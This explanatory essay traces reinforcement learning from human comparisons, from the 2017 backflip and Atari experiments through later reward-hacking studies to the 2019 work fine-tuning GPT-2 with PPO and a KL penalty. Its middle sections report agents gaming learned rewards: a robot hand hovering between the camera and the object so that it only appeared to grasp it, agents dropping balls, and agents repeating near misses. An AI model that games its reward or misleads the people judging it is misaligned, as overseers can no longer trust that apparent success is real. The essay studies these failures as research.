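The agent began by moving at random. If the run followed the usual schedule for robots, 225 of the 900 comparisons came from this stage, and those clips probably showed nothing like a flip. The rater could still choose the clip that was slightly closer to one. In 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, the writer Brian Christian imagines a rater preferring a wriggle that turns slightly in the right direction. As the agent improved, the clips differed in subtler ways, so it could learn finer points from the rater's answers. By the end, Hopper consistently flipped backwards, landed upright and did it again.

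According to OpenAI, the comparisons took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of experience in a simulation that ran much faster than real time. Dario Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that it took about 30 minutes of clicking. "Under an hour" is the safer figure, because an hour works out to four seconds per comparison, which matches the contractors' average of three to five, while 30 minutes leaves only two seconds, barely longer than a clip.

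The rater saw 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, or 45 minutes of footage if no clip appeared twice. That is about 1% of 70 hours, roughly ten times the 0.1% in DeepMind's announcement. The true share may be lower, because the published clip lengths appear inconsistent. The Farama Foundation gives Hopper's time step as 0.008 seconds, so 1.5 simulated seconds would take about 188 steps, but the 2017 paper reports robot clips of 15 to 60 steps. If Hopper's clips were 60 steps long and played in slow motion, the rater saw about 14 minutes of simulated time, or 0.3%.

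### The reward that OpenAI wrote by hand

OpenAI's staff also spent two hours writing a backflip reward themselves. They published the code, which amounts to

reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1p + 0.05s).

The four quantities come from Hopper's observations and actions at each step:

- **b** is how fast the torso is rotating backwards, in radians per second. It is negative if the torso is rotating forwards.
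- **h** is the height of the torso in metres, about 1.25 when Hopper is standing.
- **p** is the torque at each joint multiplied by the speed at which the joint is turning, added up over the three joints. In physics, torque times turning speed is power, so p is large when the robot is driving its joints hard, for example to push off the ground.
- **s** is how fast the torso is moving backwards, in metres per second.

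Because b multiplies everything else, a Hopper that jumps high without rotating earns nothing. If it rotates backwards at 5 radians per second with its torso at 1.25 metres, p at 2 and s at 1, the reward is 5 × (1 + 0.375 + 0.2 + 0.05), or about 8.1. If it rolls along the ground at the same rate, with its torso at 0.3 metres and p and s at zero, it earns about 5.5. Height, power and backward speed make a jump worth more than a roll, but the roll still earns about two thirds as much. OpenAI did not explain how its staff chose the weights, but they presumably used trial and error.

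A full turn is 2π radians, or about 6.28, however quickly the robot completes it. The sum of b over time therefore counts backward turns, and the rest of the formula adjusts how much reward each turn earns. No term measures the landing, so a robot that comes down crooked and scrambles into the next jump can earn as much as one that lands cleanly, provided it keeps turning.

OpenAI said that the hand-written reward produced a successful backflip, but one that was "a lot less elegant" than the flip trained on comparisons. It showed animations of both without analysing the difference. The reason is probably that a rater who likes clean landings can pick the clips that show them, while a programmer has to describe a clean landing using Hopper's 11 observed numbers, none of which records whether the foot is touching the ground.

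The comparison was informal. The people who judged the two backflips had developed the winning method, and with another two hours they might have added a term for the landing to the hand-written reward. That OpenAI could write a reward for the backflip at all undercuts the claim, in the preprint of the 2017 paper, that it was unclear how to hand-engineer one for these behaviours. The conference version more accurately calls them "hard-to-specify".

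### Running on one leg

The researchers taught Half-Cheetah to move forward on one of its two legs, using 800 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The robot's built-in reward depends on forward speed, so any gait that reaches a given speed gets the same reward. The raters wanted a particular gait as well as forward movement.

The paper describes the result in one sentence and a video. It does not report how fast the robot ran or how often its other leg touched the ground.

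Lee and colleagues provide better evidence that raters can control such details. Besides their own version of the backflip, they taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 comparisons and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They also trained the same robot to wave different legs and to spin in either direction. The robot might have been likely to discover a single odd behaviour anyway, but that explanation is much less plausible when its behaviour changes to match each request.

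### Driving level with other cars

The 2017 experiments included a similar test in Enduro, where the researchers trained agents towards two different goals. For the standard task, contractors preferred clips in which the agent passed other cars. For the other, which the instructions called "even mode", the agent was supposed to avoid both passing and being passed, though having no cars nearby was also acceptable. In even mode, an agent that maximised the score would do the opposite of what the raters wanted.

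After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of training, the agent stayed almost exactly level with other moving cars for a substantial part of each episode. People saw a larger share of this run than of the other Atari runs, which lasted 50 million steps. Each comparison showed two 25-step clips, so people saw about 65,000 steps in all. That is 1.6% of the run if "frames" means the agent's steps, and 6.5% if it means the game's own images, of which there are four to a step. Both shares are higher than the abstract's figure of less than 1%.

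The agent became confused when the background changed, as it does during an Enduro race with snow, fog and darkness. The paper does not say whether the policy or the reward model caused this. Rahtz, who reproduced this behaviour, attributed the problem to the reward model and suggested randomly altering the colours of the images during training so that the network would learn to ignore the background.

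Rahtz also doubted how much the reward model had learned. By the end of training, the rater's comparisons covered nearly every position the cars could take on the track, so the model might have memorised which positions were good. To test this, Rahtz proposed replacing the model with a much simpler method, which would rank the clips already compared and give each new clip the rank of the most similar old one. Nobody has reported the result, but memorisation would produce the trouble with backgrounds, because clips memorised in daylight would be little use for judging clips in snow.

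### Judged by eye

None of the three behaviours had a true reward, so the researchers could not plot a learning curve or say how close an agent came to optimal performance. Their stated procedure was to describe a goal in ordinary language, have a person judge how well the agent met it, and publish videos. They did not report what fraction of the flips succeeded, how many runs they tried, or how well agents trained in other ways did on the same goals. The only comparison was an unscored one with a backflip trained on a hand-written reward function.

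The researchers could easily have compared the two backflips better by counting successful landings, or by showing videos of both to people who did not know which was which.

The raters were also unusually well informed. They knew that the reward model learned from differences between clips, so they had a reason to look for slight progress in the early ones. A contractor comparing clips of a robot flailing on the ground might have called most pairs ties. In Enduro, contractors rewarded progress towards passing cars, which suggests that ordinary raters can do this too, but the researchers did not test them on a backflip.

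Some published descriptions obscure who gave the feedback for these behaviours. Leike and colleagues wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback "from a non-expert" could be enough, and gave backflips as an example. The introduction to the conference version also says that feedback from a non-expert was enough for the backflip and for driving with the flow of traffic, but later in the same paper the researchers state that they gave this feedback themselves.

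### Easy to recognise, hard to write down

There is much less evidence for these behaviours than for the standard tasks, but they mattered more to the case for the method. The backflip shows that comparisons can help when someone wants a behaviour and has no formula for it, whereas matching the built-in reward on Half-Cheetah shows only that they can replace a formula that already exists. Christian points out that most people would recognise a backflip, even though they could not demonstrate one with a controller for the robot's joints and would struggle to describe one in terms of torque and momentum.

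In the interview with Wiblin, Amodei said that chess and Go require very complicated behaviour, but a short program can check who has won. He contrasted this with holding a good conversation or being a useful personal assistant, where the goal itself is complicated. A programmer who tries to write it all down will probably make mistakes, while a short program will leave out much of what matters.

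The backflip is a fairly mild case of this problem, since OpenAI's formula fits on one line. The information argument also applies to comparisons, because picking one of two clips conveys at most one bit. 900 comparisons therefore convey at most about as much as 113 characters of uncompressed text. Goals that take much more information to specify will need many more answers, or more informative ones. Amodei acknowledged in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) that the results were limited to very simple environments. He suggested that raters might convey more in less time by using language or pointing to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour.

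A backflip is also easy to judge because everything that matters happens within a second or two. Christian contrasts it with asking people which of two simulated newspaper front pages from 2030 portrays a happier world. In that case, recognising the better option may be as hard as describing it.

Since 2023, language models have made it much easier to write rewards for robots. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a short description of a goal and a Python summary of the robot's environment, and asked it to write the reward as code. Without any example rewards to copy, GPT-4 wrote one for a Hopper backflip, and the agent trained on it succeeded in all 100 test runs. The researchers judged success by watching videos, as in 2017, but this time they counted the successes. OpenAI's own backflip formula may have helped GPT-4, since it had been on the web for six years and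 could have been in the training data. But GPT-4 also wrote a reward for a front flip, which worked in 99 of 100 runs.

*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes Eureka, a similar system tested on a larger set of tasks, in which a language model writes a reward function and revises it using a summary of how training went. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. For movements that a program can describe using positions, speeds and forces, the difficulty of writing a reward is therefore a weaker reason to collect comparisons than it was in 2017.

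People still have to check whether the result is what they wanted. When Xie and colleagues asked for a reward that would make the four-legged Ant lie down, the instruction did not specify which way up, and the trained robot lay in an orientation the user did not want. The user watched the video and explained in one sentence which way the torso should face. GPT-4 then rewrote the reward, and the next agent lay down correctly. On the harder task of stacking one cube on another with a robot arm, two rounds of such comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% in the best case. This is close to the richer feedback Amodei had suggested. The person giving the feedback saw only videos and a learning curve, not the code.

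## 2017 and 2018: reward hacking when human feedback stopped

Other videos from the 2017 experiments showed unwanted behaviour. A Pong agent kept returning the ball without trying to win, and a robot hand hovered in front of an object instead of grasping it. In a 2018 follow-up study, agents in Pong and Breakout sometimes earned more reward by dropping the ball.

More comparisons would have helped only the first of these agents. Its reward model was wrong about situations that no rater had compared, so new comparisons could have corrected it. Raters misjudged what the robot hand was doing, and the agents that dropped the ball were doing roughly what their raters had rewarded. More comparisons from the same raters would have repeated those mistakes.

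### Pong with all the comparisons at the start

In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning and then trained the agent without further feedback. Each Atari reward model learned from 5,000 synthetic labels, slightly fewer than the usual 5,500. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

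The problem was the timing of the labels, since fewer had been enough for Pong when the researchers spread them over the whole run.

Comparisons made at the start of training can cover only what an untrained agent does. In Pong, such an agent moves its paddle at random and loses almost every point, so its clips show few long rallies and very few points won. The reward model can learn from these clips that losing a point is bad, but not much else.

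The policy then trains on this reward model and gets better at returning the ball. Rallies, which were rare in the labelled clips, now make up most of what the agent does. Christiano and colleagues attribute the problem to the "nonstationarity of the occupancy distribution", meaning that the mix of situations an agent encounters changes with its policy. The reward model still scores every step of a rally, but those scores are guesses based on quite different clips.

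Some of the reward model's guesses about unfamiliar behaviour are too high and others too low. Training favours the high ones because it makes actions with high predicted reward more probable, whether or not the prediction is right. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 unfamiliar behaviours that all have a true reward of 0, and the reward model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 2.5 on average, and the agent will settle on the behaviour that received it. This error stays if the labels are offline. With online labels, a rater would soon see clips of the behaviour, and its predicted reward would fall once it started losing comparisons.

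In Pong, the reward model may have encouraged long rallies even without overrating them. Suppose it gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else. An agent that returns every ball then gets 0, the highest possible total. An agent that attacks and wins four points for each one it loses comes out 3 points ahead in the game but gets −1 from the reward model.

This fits the 2017 paper's explanation that the model had captured only part of the true reward. Leike and colleagues instead describe a model that predicts too much reward in situations without feedback, and write that the agent came to prefer rallying to winning a point. Neither account reports what the model predicted for a won point, so both errors are possible.

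### Why a larger set of offline comparisons may not help

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether far more data would solve the problem. They fitted reward models to 52,326 synthetic comparisons on three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The behaviour came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random noise added. The reward models were very accurate on new comparisons of the same kind, but agents trained on them did badly:

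| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success rate of agents trained on the learned reward | Success rate of agents trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing agents than for the successful ones, so the failures came from the learned reward rather than from reinforcement learning.

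In the feeding task, almost every run approached the person's mouth from the front, so the reward model could predict the comparisons from either the spoon's distance to the mouth or how far in front of the mouth the spoon was. It learned the second measure. The two are equal when the spoon is directly in front of the mouth, but 10 centimetres behind it the distance is 10 and the second measure is −10, which the model scored higher than reaching the mouth. The agent therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

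The reaching agent folded its arm and spun very fast. The reward model correctly rated runs with a folded arm below runs that reached the target, but it also gave more reward for higher joint speed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned rewards, explains why such errors can become extreme. Many neural networks, including the 2017 reward models, extrapolate in a straight line when an input goes far beyond their training data, so the predicted reward can grow without limit.

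High accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't show that a reward is safe to optimise. Those comparisons come from the same kind of behaviour as the training data, but the agent is trained towards whatever behaviour has the highest predicted reward, whether or not it resembles that data. In some experiments by Tien and colleagues, a more accurate reward model even produced a worse agent.

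### A robot hand between the camera and the object

OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 results describes a failure that does not appear in the paper. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, credit the example to the 2017 paper. So does *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of cases where a system satisfied the letter of its objective but not the intention. OpenAI's account, a short passage and an animation, does not give the number of comparisons or how often the hand behaved this way.

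The video came from a single camera, so a hand between the camera and the ball could look much like a hand grasping the ball. Moving the hand there is also easier than grasping, so an agent will probably find it by chance sooner. Once raters have preferred a few such clips, the reward model predicts a high reward for this behavior and the policy does it more often. This can happen without the agent representing the rater or the camera.

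The reward model correctly predicted which clips the raters would choose. Even given the exact positions of the hand and the object, it would have learned to reward hovering, because it was trained on the raters' choices. More choices of the same kind would have made its predictions more confident.

OpenAI's researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the raters to judge. This fix depended on someone noticing that the hand was holding nothing. Such failures are harder to notice in tasks more complicated than picking up a ball, as raters of language models later found. Synthetic labels could not have revealed the failure, because a program computes them from the true reward rather than from the image.

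### Nine Atari games with demonstrations

In 2018, six researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI tried to give the reward model a wider range of behaviour to learn from by adding recordings of a skilled human player to the 2017 method. Their paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, argued that an agent exploring at random produces clips too similar for a rater to teach it much, and that comparisons convey only a few hundred bits an hour. Three of the six, Leike, Legg and Amodei, had also worked on the 2017 paper.

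The 2018 experiments used six of the seven Atari games from 2017, leaving out Space Invaders because there were no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent is very unlikely to make progress by chance. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game.

The agent first trained to imitate the demonstrations. It then played, and a rater compared 500 pairs of clips from its play. In some runs, the software added another 1,000 comparisons by pairing each of these clips with one from the demonstrations and marking the demonstration as better. After a second round of training on the demonstrations, the agent played for 50 million steps. The reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time, then trained on an updated set of comparisons. Human raters supplied new comparisons about every six hours.

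A full run used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour. The researchers also tried runs with a half, a quarter and a sixth as many. The agent was a version of DQN, a value-based algorithm, and they used one reward model instead of three.

With demonstrations and only about 1,000 comparisons, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, and without them the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. The next table gives average scores for the full number of synthetic labels plus the automatic comparisons:

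| Game | Human demonstrator | Agent trained on comparisons | Agent trained on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
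| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents trained on comparisons did worst in Seaquest, where they never learned to bring the submarine up for air. Running out of air ended the game, but the penalty was small, and staying down gave the agent more time to shoot enemies. Comparisons also reveal little about how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 in the same way as it loses to one worth 100, so the reward model undervalued bringing divers to the surface compared with shooting.

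#### Raters who rewarded the wrong thing

In separate runs, contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning made the comparisons. Their answers worked better than synthetic labels in BeamRider, about as well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of their answers were wrong. When the researchers added errors to the synthetic labels at those rates, results got much worse only in Montezuma's Revenge, so carelessness cannot explain the poor results in Breakout and Pong.

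In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward models learned this priority, so an agent could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. If a hit gives a reward of 1, a dropped ball gives −0.3, and the discount factor is 0.99, an agent that lets a difficult ball go and hits an easy one 20 steps later gets −0.3 + 0.99²⁰, or about 0.52, even though it loses a point in Pong's own scoring.

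The instructions may have contributed in Breakout. The 2017 guide for that game first told raters that the agent should hit the ball with the paddle, and then mentioned breaking blocks. If the 2018 contractors had the same guide, they were partly following its instructions.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the human rater penalised the agent for dying, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. Raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They presumably meant to encourage exploration but created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour. Such hints can also help, as when raters rewarded the 2017 agent for partial progress in Enduro.

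#### New agents trained on frozen reward models

Ibarz and colleagues also tested how well the learned rewards worked without further feedback. For each game, they froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than those trained with online labels, even though having a fully trained reward model from the first step should have made the task easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed.

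*Specification Gaming Examples* quotes descriptions of the agents' behavior. In Hero, the agent collected reward for shots that barely missed a spider. In Montezuma's Revenge, it moved in a way that seemed to lead to grabbing a key but didn't. In Private Eye, its moves seemed to lead to capturing a suspect.

All three agents had found rewards that came before they succeeded. Training gives credit to the steps shortly before a success, which can help an agent learn. But an agent can often repeat a near miss, while it can shoot a given spider only once. Suppose the reward model gives 1 for hitting the spider and 0.3 for a near miss, which the agent can repeat every ten steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, repeating the near miss indefinitely is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 3.1, more than three times as much as the hit.

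Rewarding progress is safe if the agent has to give the reward back when it retreats. Krakovna and colleagues note that extra rewards for progress can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means that they have the form

extra reward = γΦ(new situation) − Φ(old situation),

where Φ is any fixed rating of situations. If Φ is 1 next to the key and 0 elsewhere, approaching the key earns 0.99 and backing away costs 1, so an agent gains nothing by going back and forth. The loss used to train the reward model does nothing to enforce this form.

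### How far online feedback prevents reward hacking

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model, and concluded that online feedback is effective at preventing it in Atari games. In the online runs, the game score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but it later recovered. Once an agent exploits an error often enough, clips of the exploit reach the rater, who can mark it down. The researchers compared this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs chosen to make it fail.

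This is good evidence about errors in unlabelled situations, but the conclusion is too broad if reward hacking means scoring well through behaviour the designers did not want. The agents that let the ball past them in Pong and Breakout had human feedback throughout training, as did the passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge. The Seaquest agents never surfaced, even though a program kept giving them accurate comparisons. The researchers class the human-labelled cases as misalignment between the rater's goal and the game's, and use "reward hacking" only for exploits of the reward model's errors. Their conclusion holds under that narrower definition.

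#### When the reward works only for the original agent

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues looked more closely at what online feedback achieves. They trained a reward model and an agent together, then froze the reward model and trained new agents on it. Their main test used Half-Cheetah with 2,000 synthetic comparisons and varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new agents on each one.

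The longer the original agent trained, the better it ran and the worse the new agents did. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the mix of clips in the comparisons explains this. When the original agent trained for 8 million total steps, its clips mostly showed good running, whereas with 1 million they covered bad, mediocre and good running more evenly. A reward model that has seen mostly good running can tell a fast stride from a slightly slower one, but it may give little useful guidance to a new agent that is still moving at random. Such an agent may therefore fail without exploiting any particular error in the reward model.

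By this reasoning, discarding all but the latest 3,000 comparisons may have made the 2017 Atari reward models harder to reuse. But keeping old comparisons is not enough, because Ibarz and colleagues kept all of theirs and still had the problem in three games.

A second experiment by McKinney and colleagues tested whether averaging several reward models helps. The agent was placed in a 20 by 20 grid divided into two rooms and earned reward by staying in one of them. The original agent rarely visited the other room, so the reward model had little data about it and sometimes predicted very high rewards there. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many did much worse and scored near zero. With an average of five models, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

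If the errors of five networks were independent, averaging would reduce their standard deviation to 1/√5, or about 45%, of a single network's, so a false prediction would be less likely to exceed the real reward. The original agents performed about the same either way, so testing only those agents would have shown no benefit. The same could be true of the three reward models in the 2017 experiments, which the researchers judged only by the agents trained alongside them. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network, which may have made their frozen reward models easier to exploit.

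These results come from simple environments, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the remedies may not work at a larger scale. In another small grid, training the original agent for longer did not hurt the new agents. Learned rewards also don't always fail when researchers reuse them. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) repeated the test on two simulated walking tasks. On the two-legged walker, new agents usually did slightly worse than the original ones. On the four-legged robot, they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of comparisons and the type of reward model.

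Online feedback can therefore train one agent well without producing a reward that is correct in general. It fixes the errors that this agent runs into, and a new agent may run into others. This matters if engineers hope to reuse the reward model to train a more capable agent later, or to inspect it to find out what the agent is trying to achieve, but not if they only need the trained policy. McKinney and colleagues argue that when a learned reward can't train a new agent, the method has really learned a policy and has used the reward only as an aid to learning it.

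Even with a single agent, raters giving online feedback can mark down a behaviour only after the agent has produced it, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out. In an Atari game this does no harm, but a physical robot could injure someone the first time it tries something new. The paper suggests also asking people about behaviour that has not happened yet, for example by showing them generated videos of hypothetical situations. It adds that such videos might leave out important details or make no sense to viewers, and that describing the dangers in words may be more practical.

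## 2019 and 2020: the method moves to text

In September 2019, OpenAI applied the 2017 method to a language model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, released earlier that year, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles. Four of the eight authors had worked on the earlier studies: Christiano and Tom Brown on the 2017 paper, Geoffrey Irving on the 2018 one, and Amodei on both.

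They expected people to explain complicated goals to AI systems in words. Several proposals for supervising stronger systems, such as having two models debate a question in front of a person, also depended on language.

### A policy that could already write

Reinforcement learning terms fit language models quite well. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The text so far is the observation, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, whereas an Atari agent has at most 18 joystick actions.

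An untrained policy with that many actions would write gibberish, and raters would learn nothing from comparing its samples. Ziegler and colleagues instead started from a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2, already trained to predict text from the web. For the story tasks, they first trained it further on books. The reward model also began as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number. It therefore didn't have to learn English from the raters' answers, whereas the 2017 reward models had to learn about their games and robots from scratch.

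| | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at the start | Random | Pretrained language model |
| Options per question | 2 | 4 |
| What the reward model scores | Each step, with the scores added up over a clip | A whole text, once |
| Number of reward models | 3, averaged | 1 |
| Learning algorithm | TRPO or A2C | PPO |
| Term that keeps the policy varied | Entropy bonus | KL penalty |

Raters saw an opening passage or an article with four candidate texts and picked the best. Reading a long article takes most of the time, so it makes sense to get more than one bit of information out of it. A choice among four conveys up to two bits. If the reward model gives the four texts scores r₁ to r₄ and the rater picks text b, the loss is

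loss = −log[ exp(r_b) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)) ].

With two texts, this is the Bradley-Terry loss from 2017 without the allowance for raters' mistakes. If four texts have scores of 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the predicted chance that the rater picks the first is 2.72/5.97, or about 46%. The loss is 0.79 if the rater picks the first text and 2.29 if the rater picks the last.

The reward model scores the text only once it is complete, so the learning algorithm has to determine how much each token contributed to the score. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 1, so the final score counts as much for the first token as for the last.

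Other parts of the 2017 design stayed, including the use of comparisons. The researchers had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good raters used the scale differently, and their standards drifted as the policy improved. Asking raters to choose the best text avoided both problems. The researchers also kept the reward model separate from the policy and rescaled its scores, now to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on texts from the starting model. They had tried combining the two models in one network, hoping the reward model would improve along with the policy and be harder to exploit. This failed because the policy trained on 2 million texts and the reward model on at most 60,000 comparisons. To train both together, they had to repeat the comparisons so often that the network memorised them.

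### PPO in place of TRPO and A2C

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO a month after the human-preferences paper appeared. Like TRPO, it limits how far one update can move the policy. TRPO enforces its limit with a fairly complicated calculation that doesn't work with some common network designs, such as those that use dropout. PPO changes the quantity being maximised instead:

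maximise E[ min( kA, clip(k, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ].

Here k is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, A is the action's advantage, and "clip" replaces any k outside the range with the nearest endpoint. Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2 for ε.

The action in the TRPO example has an advantage of 0.27 and an old probability of 0.20. Raising its probability to 0.24 makes k equal to 1.2. Raising it further does not increase the objective, so the update stops pushing it up. The limit is one-sided because the formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms. If the action's probability has fallen to 0.10, the unclipped term is smaller (0.135 against 0.216), so the formula uses it and the update still raises the probability.

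The limit makes it fairly safe to learn from the same batch several times, which A2C does not do. Ziegler and colleagues used each batch four times. With agents trained on the true reward in seven of the eight robot tasks from the 2017 preference study, clipping scored 0.82 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The best version with a KL penalty on each update scored 0.74, and one with no limit scored −0.39.

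On 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest in 30, but ACER, a more complicated method, had the best final score in 28 and PPO in 19. A2C came first in one game by either measure. PPO's simplicity probably mattered more for language models. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO as an approximation to TRPO's limit that takes little compute.

### The KL penalty

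Since PPO, like TRPO, limits only each separate update, Ziegler and colleagues added a penalty for the policy's total distance from the starting model. The policy trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ],

where x is the prompt, y is the text written in reply, r is the reward model's score, π is the policy being trained and ρ is the starting model, which never changes. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

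Suppose the reward model scores one summary 2.0 and another 1.5, and the policy has become e¹⁰ times as likely as the starting model to write the first and e² times as likely to write the second. Subtracting β times the logarithm of each ratio (10 and 2) from the score gives the total reward. With β at 0.1, the value the researchers used for news articles, the totals are 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0 and 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, so the second summary has the higher total despite its lower score. With β at 0.03, which they used for Reddit posts, the totals are 1.70 and 1.44, so the first is higher.

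The log ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's, averaged over the policy's own texts, is the KL divergence in nats. Ziegler and colleagues allowed a divergence of 10 nats in one of their story tasks, where the policy wrote 24 tokens at a time. That is 0.42 nats per token, so a typical token was about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the original GPT-2.

The penalty had three purposes. It rewarded variety, as the entropy bonus did in 2017. It kept the policy close to the kind of text that the raters compared, where the reward model's scores were meaningful. In the story tasks it was also part of the goal, because raters judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the stories coherent and on topic.

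Two runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments the researchers chose a target distance and let the software adjust β. At each update, the software could change β by up to 2%, raising it when the policy was too far from the starting model and lowering it when the policy was too close.

#### The best possible policy

Given a reward model and a value of β, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact formula:

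π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put the two terms of the reward under one logarithm. The average reward is then

E[R] = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can do better.

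For example, suppose there are only two possible replies. The starting model writes the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. With β at 1, the best policy writes the second reply 23% of the time (0.1e/(0.9 + 0.1e)). With β at 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. A reply that the starting model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

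The formula also shows that the penalty can be weak. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, raising a text's reward by one point, which is one standard deviation of the scores, makes it about 22,000 times as likely relative to the others. Training usually stops well short of this optimum. In a test with synthetic labels, where the researchers could estimate the best achievable reward, their policies were clearly below it after 2 million texts but closed most of the gap with further training. Nobody can compute π* directly for real text, because the sum in Z(x) has too many terms, but direct preference optimisation, a later method, uses the formula to avoid training a separate reward model.

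### Other researchers working on text

The penalty predates the 2017 paper. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) used it to improve a network that wrote melodies. The network had been trained on existing music to predict the next note, but its tunes lacked direction. The researchers rewarded it for following rules of music theory and penalised it for diverging from a fixed copy of the original network, so that it kept what it had learned from real melodies. Listeners rated the new tunes as significantly more pleasing. The researchers also used the method to design molecules. They argued that such a penalty was useful when a hand-written reward could not be fully trusted, and a learned reward cannot be fully trusted either.

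Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, then combined the penalty with human feedback. They let people chat with more than 40 dialogue models over several months. They thought asking for explicit ratings would not scale, so they took rewards from the conversations themselves, such as how positive people's replies were and how long they kept talking. Their system learned from a fixed set of conversations and couldn't try new replies, so it tended to overrate replies that the data did not cover. The penalty reduced this error by keeping the system close to a pretrained model. They used a value-based algorithm rather than policy gradients.

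At least two other groups learned rewards for text from explicit human judgements. Ziegler and colleagues credit Kreutzer and colleagues with doing so for machine translation in 2018, and describe a 2019 study by Böhm and colleagues as concurrent with their own. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), Böhm's group learned a reward from ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred the resulting policy to one trained on ROUGE, a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one.

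The 2017 paper was therefore one of several sources of RLHF for language models. Without it, other groups would probably still have trained language models on human judgements, though perhaps using ratings or signals from conversations instead of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues combined the comparisons and reward model from 2017 with Jaques's penalty, and used much larger pretrained networks for the policy and the reward model. They say that Böhm's group studied the learned reward for news summaries in more detail, while their own study covered more tasks at a larger scale.

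### Changing the style of a story

In the two simpler tasks, GPT-2 continued an excerpt from a book. Raters picked the most positive and happy continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The researchers then had three raters compare continuations from different models on 1,024 new excerpts and counted the majority's choice.

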